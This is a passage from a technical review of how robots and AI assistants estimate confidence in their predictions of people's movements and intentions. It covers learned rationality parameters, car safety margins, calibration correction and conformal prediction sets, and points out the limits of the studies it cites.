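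Surprisingly, the low-confidence robot came closer to people at the spill than the robot that learned β, possibly because a low β is still a definite prediction. When β is zero, the modelled person picks a new direction at random for every step and tends to stay near the starting point. After ten steps, someone walking straight to an unlisted goal would be ten steps away, but this model gives less than a 1 in 500 chance that the person is eight or more steps away. A robot with a 1% threshold could then plan a path through the place the person is heading for.

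The people in the recordings couldn't react to the quadcopter. Fisac and colleagues also demonstrated the system with a real quadcopter and a person, but their measurements come from the simulations. They report distances and travel times but don't say whether collisions or near-collisions were as rare as the forecasts implied.

### Updating a car's safety margin

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applied the idea to a neural network that forecasts how drivers will steer and accelerate. The network outputs a normal distribution with covariance Σ, which the car replaces with Σ/β. Setting β = 1 means full confidence in the network and leaves Σ unchanged. At 0.03, the lowest value used, the standard deviations are almost six times as large.

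The car then computes every position the other driver could reach within three seconds using any sequence of controls in the allowed range. This avoids the random-walk problem because the set includes the positions a driver would reach by turning steadily in one direction. Computing the set from scratch takes too long on the road, so the researchers trained another neural network beforehand on a family of such sets. Checking for a possible collision then took 0.0037 seconds on average.

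They tested this in two simulated traffic scenes, with a car approaching at 21 metres per second. The comparison car used the same planner but always relied on the network.

| Scene | Distance from the stop line when the car detected a possible collision, β learned | Same, network always trusted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver makes a U-turn from the far lane | 52.5 m | 10.5 m | Only the second car crashed |
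| Driver ignores a stop sign | 47.8 m | 5.8 m | Only the second car crashed |

At that speed, even the hardest braking the researchers allowed needs about 22 metres, so the second car could not have stopped in time. The researchers chose both scenes because the network was likely to fail in them, and they tuned the lowest β by hand on them. The results show that the method can prevent a crash, but not how often it would make a car brake unnecessarily.

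The lowest β also affects how quickly trust returns. With two controls, a perfectly predicted action multiplies the odds of full confidence by 1/β_low, which is 33 when the lowest β is 0.03 and 10 when it is 0.1. In the U-turn scene, confidence did return later when the researchers raised the lowest β.

The "safety assurance" is not a probability that the car will be safe. To keep the set of positions from growing too large, the researchers allowed only the central 7.5% of the distribution for each control. Even at the lowest β, that range has only about a 41% probability under the network's original forecast. The set is wider than this suggests because it lets the driver hold an extreme value for three seconds, but nobody has shown how often real drivers stay inside it.

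### Learning the goal and β in a crowded room

A robot among several people has to update its forecasts for all of them quickly. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second and a robot coming the other way at 1 metre per second get 24 cm closer in a tenth of a second. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues sped up the updates by running them on a graphics processor. Their robot keeps a joint belief about each person's goal and β, draws 8,192 pairs from it and simulates a path for each pair.

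It can update the forecast for one person about 125 times a second on a graphics processor. The researchers describe this as 300 times faster, but they are comparing it with an unoptimised program on an ordinary processor. The graphics processor is about 29 times faster than a compiled version of that program.

They then had a robot patrol a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room while people walked between random goals. The robot updated its forecasts 11 times a second with five people and 21 possible goals, and 45 times a second with two people and eight goals. In the latter case it drove at up to 1.1 metres per second.

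The first version was too cautious, because the forecasts for several people filled most of the free space. The researchers therefore ruled out sudden fast movement by anyone who was standing still. They also reset the belief about a person's goal and β whenever that person left a goal. The reset helps when people change goals on arrival but not when they turn round halfway, and the paper's update formula has no smoothing step to cover that case.

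There were also some near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and the people. They don't say how many there were or compare the robot with one that used a fixed β. The navigation tests show that joint inference is fast enough for a real room, but not that it makes the robot safer. (Yin and colleagues' simulations, in the previous section, did compare learned and fixed β while goals switched.)

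### Three ways of learning a precision

The robot's β, the Gamma hyperprior and the hierarchical Gaussian filter (HGF) all let an agent learn a precision from behaviour, but they discount old evidence differently.

| Method | What it learns | How old evidence fades | Does it learn how fast to forget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma hyperprior | How noisy the behaviour is | Not at all, unless the designer adds a discount | No |
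| Robot's β | How well the model predicts the person | At a fixed rate, through smoothing | No |
| HGF | The intention and how fast it changes | At a rate that depends on estimated volatility | Yes, within limits set by ϑ |

With a fixed rate, the designer has to decide in advance how long a lapse in predictability usually lasts. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) uses only the last two time steps, with five values of its confidence parameter. Such a short memory suits a sudden swerve, but it would work less well for someone who paces about on the phone for ten minutes, because a few steps that happen to point towards a known goal would restore the robot's confidence.

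The HGF's top level could adapt to such a person, but it tracks how fast the intention changes, not whether the model fits. A designer could combine the two by treating the logarithm of β as a drifting quantity with a volatility parent. The robot would then learn how often its model stops working for each person, although it would first need to see the model fail several times. None of these robot studies tried this.

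### What a low β leaves open

A low β doesn't show whether the person is clumsy, wants something that isn't on the list, or is avoiding an obstacle missing from the robot's model. A quadcopter can keep its distance in all three cases, but an assistant that helps someone move a robot arm needs to distinguish them, because it should steady a clumsy person's movements, ask about an unlisted goal, and change the route but keep the goal if there is an obstacle.

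*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) describes an assistant that asks the user to demonstrate a new goal when it has low confidence in all the goals it knows. This helps if a goal is missing, but if confidence is low because the user has a tremor, the assistant would learn a shaky version of a goal it already had.

The pattern of the errors could help show why a person does not fit the model. A clumsy person's errors occur everywhere and fall on both sides of the best path. An unknown obstacle produces errors at one place, where different people make the same detour. With a new goal, the errors all point the same way and continue until the person arrives. A single β loses this information because it records only the size of the errors.

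Other measures of misfit have the same limitation. *CERNet* (2025) uses a robot's prediction error as a sign of confidence. In each of 260 trials, someone moved the robot's arm along the path of one of 26 letters, and the robot's final error was lower when it had recognised the letter correctly. The robot had trained on every path, so the test doesn't show how it would respond to an unfamiliar one.

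### Correcting the stated confidence

Some assistants use confidence values that aren't probabilities. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), a robot scores each object by how well the user's command points towards it (weight 0.3) and how close it is (weight 0.7). The researchers tuned the weights in a small pilot study. If someone puts a second cup right beside the first, the score for the first cup stays the same, although the probability that the user wants it should roughly halve.

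Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) measured calibration in *When to Act*. Their system predicts a person's next action, such as reaching, pouring or cutting, from two seconds of gaze, hand and scene data that end half a second before the action starts. They tested it on kitchen recordings of people who weren't in its training data. It picked the correct action from 21 classes 40% of the time, but its calibration error was 0.403. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 80%.

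The researchers then used recordings of other people to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into the observed frequency of being right. This reduced the calibration error to 0.039 and left accuracy almost unchanged. An assistive device would act only when the corrected confidence exceeded a threshold τ. If the calibration error above the threshold is at most e, the device is right at least τ − e of the time when it acts. The measured 0.039 can't be used as e because it is an average over all confidence levels.

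The correction also depends on future users resembling those in the recordings. Gaus and colleagues designed the system for a device that helps people with tremor or ataxia, a disorder of coordination, and the relation between confidence and accuracy could differ for them. The researchers didn't separately examine moments when people changed their minds.

### A set of intentions with a guarantee

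Instead of giving a probability for one intention, an assistant can give a set of intentions that should include the right one, say, 90% of the time. Conformal prediction is a way to build such sets from any model's probabilities, even badly calibrated ones. In its simplest form, the assistant:

1. takes n past cases in which the true intention is known, and scores each as one minus the probability the model gave to that intention;
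2. sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest as its threshold, where k is (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up;
3. gives a new user the set of all intentions whose score is at or below the threshold.

For example, with 99 past cases, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every intention with a probability of at least 15% under the model. For a user with probabilities of 70% for A, 20% for B and 10% for C, the set is A and B. If the model had often been confidently wrong in the past, that score would be higher and the set larger.

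*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains why the guarantee holds. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 scores. The chance that it is among the k smallest is therefore k/(n + 1), or 90% here. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds even if the model is wrong, but that it doesn't ensure small prediction sets.

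The sets can be too large to be useful. *Uncertainty-Aware Action Segmentation for Human-to-Robot Assembly Teleoperation* (2026) tested a system that recognises which of 22 actions is under way. The target was for the sets to include the right action 93% of the time. They included it 96.5% of the time but contained 21 actions on average. Using a separate threshold for each action reduced the average to about 17.

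A robot can use the size of a set of candidate plans to decide whether to act or ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (the 2023 paper that introduced KnowNo) applied this to robots that plan with a language model. According to *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question and returns a subset of the candidate plans. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, added the option "none of the above". Their robot acts if the set contains one action, asks the user if it contains several, and requests a demonstration if it contains only "none of the above". In ambiguous situations, their method did 30% better than earlier methods that didn't calibrate the model's choices.

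That last option means none of the robot's proposed actions would do what the user asked. It doesn't cover a user whose goal the robot has never considered. An ordinary conformal set can't include an unlisted goal, so each such user counts as a miss. If 5% of users want something unlisted, a 90% guarantee is still possible, because it allows 10% to be misses. If 12% do, no set of listed goals can meet the guarantee.

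#### What a change of mind does to the guarantee

Like good average calibration, the guarantee can hold overall and still fail just after a change of mind. Suppose the set contains the right intention 95% of the time at ordinary moments but only 45% of the time just after a change. If 10% of the moments in the past data come just after a change, the average is 90%. A new user who changes their mind more often, so that 30% of moments come just after a change, isn't exchangeable with the earlier users. For this user, the set contains the right intention only 80% of the time.

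*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that changes in how operators behave can break the guarantee in this way. The robot can also cause the shift. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) notes that people adjust their movements to a robot, so a new robot plan makes them move differently from when the thresholds were set.

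Moments within one session aren't exchangeable either, because each depends on what happened before. Yuan and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case and score it by its worst moment. If a 90% target is met, the set includes the right answer at every moment in 90% of tasks, including just after a change of mind. This guarantee is much stronger, but it needs larger sets and still assumes that new users change their minds about as often as earlier ones. If fewer than one task in ten involves a change of mind, the method could fail in every one of those tasks and still meet its target.

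Another option is to use separate thresholds for different situations. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) does this for different types of image search, and its system asks the user a question when the set is large. An assistant could likewise have a separate threshold for the first few steps after a surprising action. It can't have one for the steps after a person changes their mind, because it doesn't know when that happens.

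Adaptive conformal inference does not assume that data are exchangeable, as *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) explains. It widens the prediction sets after a miss and narrows them slightly after each success. With a target of 10% misses, one miss widens the sets by as much as nine successes narrow them. This keeps the long-run share of misses close to the target, but the sets widen only after the first miss, and in crowd navigation the method needs a long warm-up. *Conformalized Teleoperation* (2024) uses it to bound how a robot should interpret a user's control inputs.

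The adaptive method also needs feedback on whether each set was right. This feedback is easy to get when the method predicts movement, because the person's next position soon becomes visible. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) used conformal regions for the paths of cars and could check their coverage this way. Coverage stayed close to the target, although the regions grew at lane changes and intersections. An intention may never become visible, so an assistant might have to ask the user whether each prediction was right. Even for movement, few studies use conformal methods, partly because the standard benchmarks don't reward them, according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025).

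### Language-model assistants

Assistants based on language models infer intentions from what people write or say. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) measured the calibration of 41 such models as they assigned 500 user requests to intents. Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.173 in its base version and 0.066 after training to follow instructions. SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct was heavily overconfident, with an error of 0.768. The study took each model's confidence from the probability of the words in its answer, which depends partly on the length of the intent's name. Both models are small and date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest current assistants.

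Each request in that test had one correct label, but a real request may be ambiguous. Yuan and colleagues report that models that judge both images and text can be overconfident when instructions are unclear. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), language models state their confidence directly, but about four-choice questions with known answers rather than about what a user wants.

No published study appears to have measured how well calibrated a language-model assistant's guesses about a user's goal are when the user changes their mind during a conversation or wants something outside the list of goals the assistant is considering. Researchers could test this by giving people a goal, telling some of them to switch at a known point, and asking the assistant after each message for the probability of each listed goal and of "something else".
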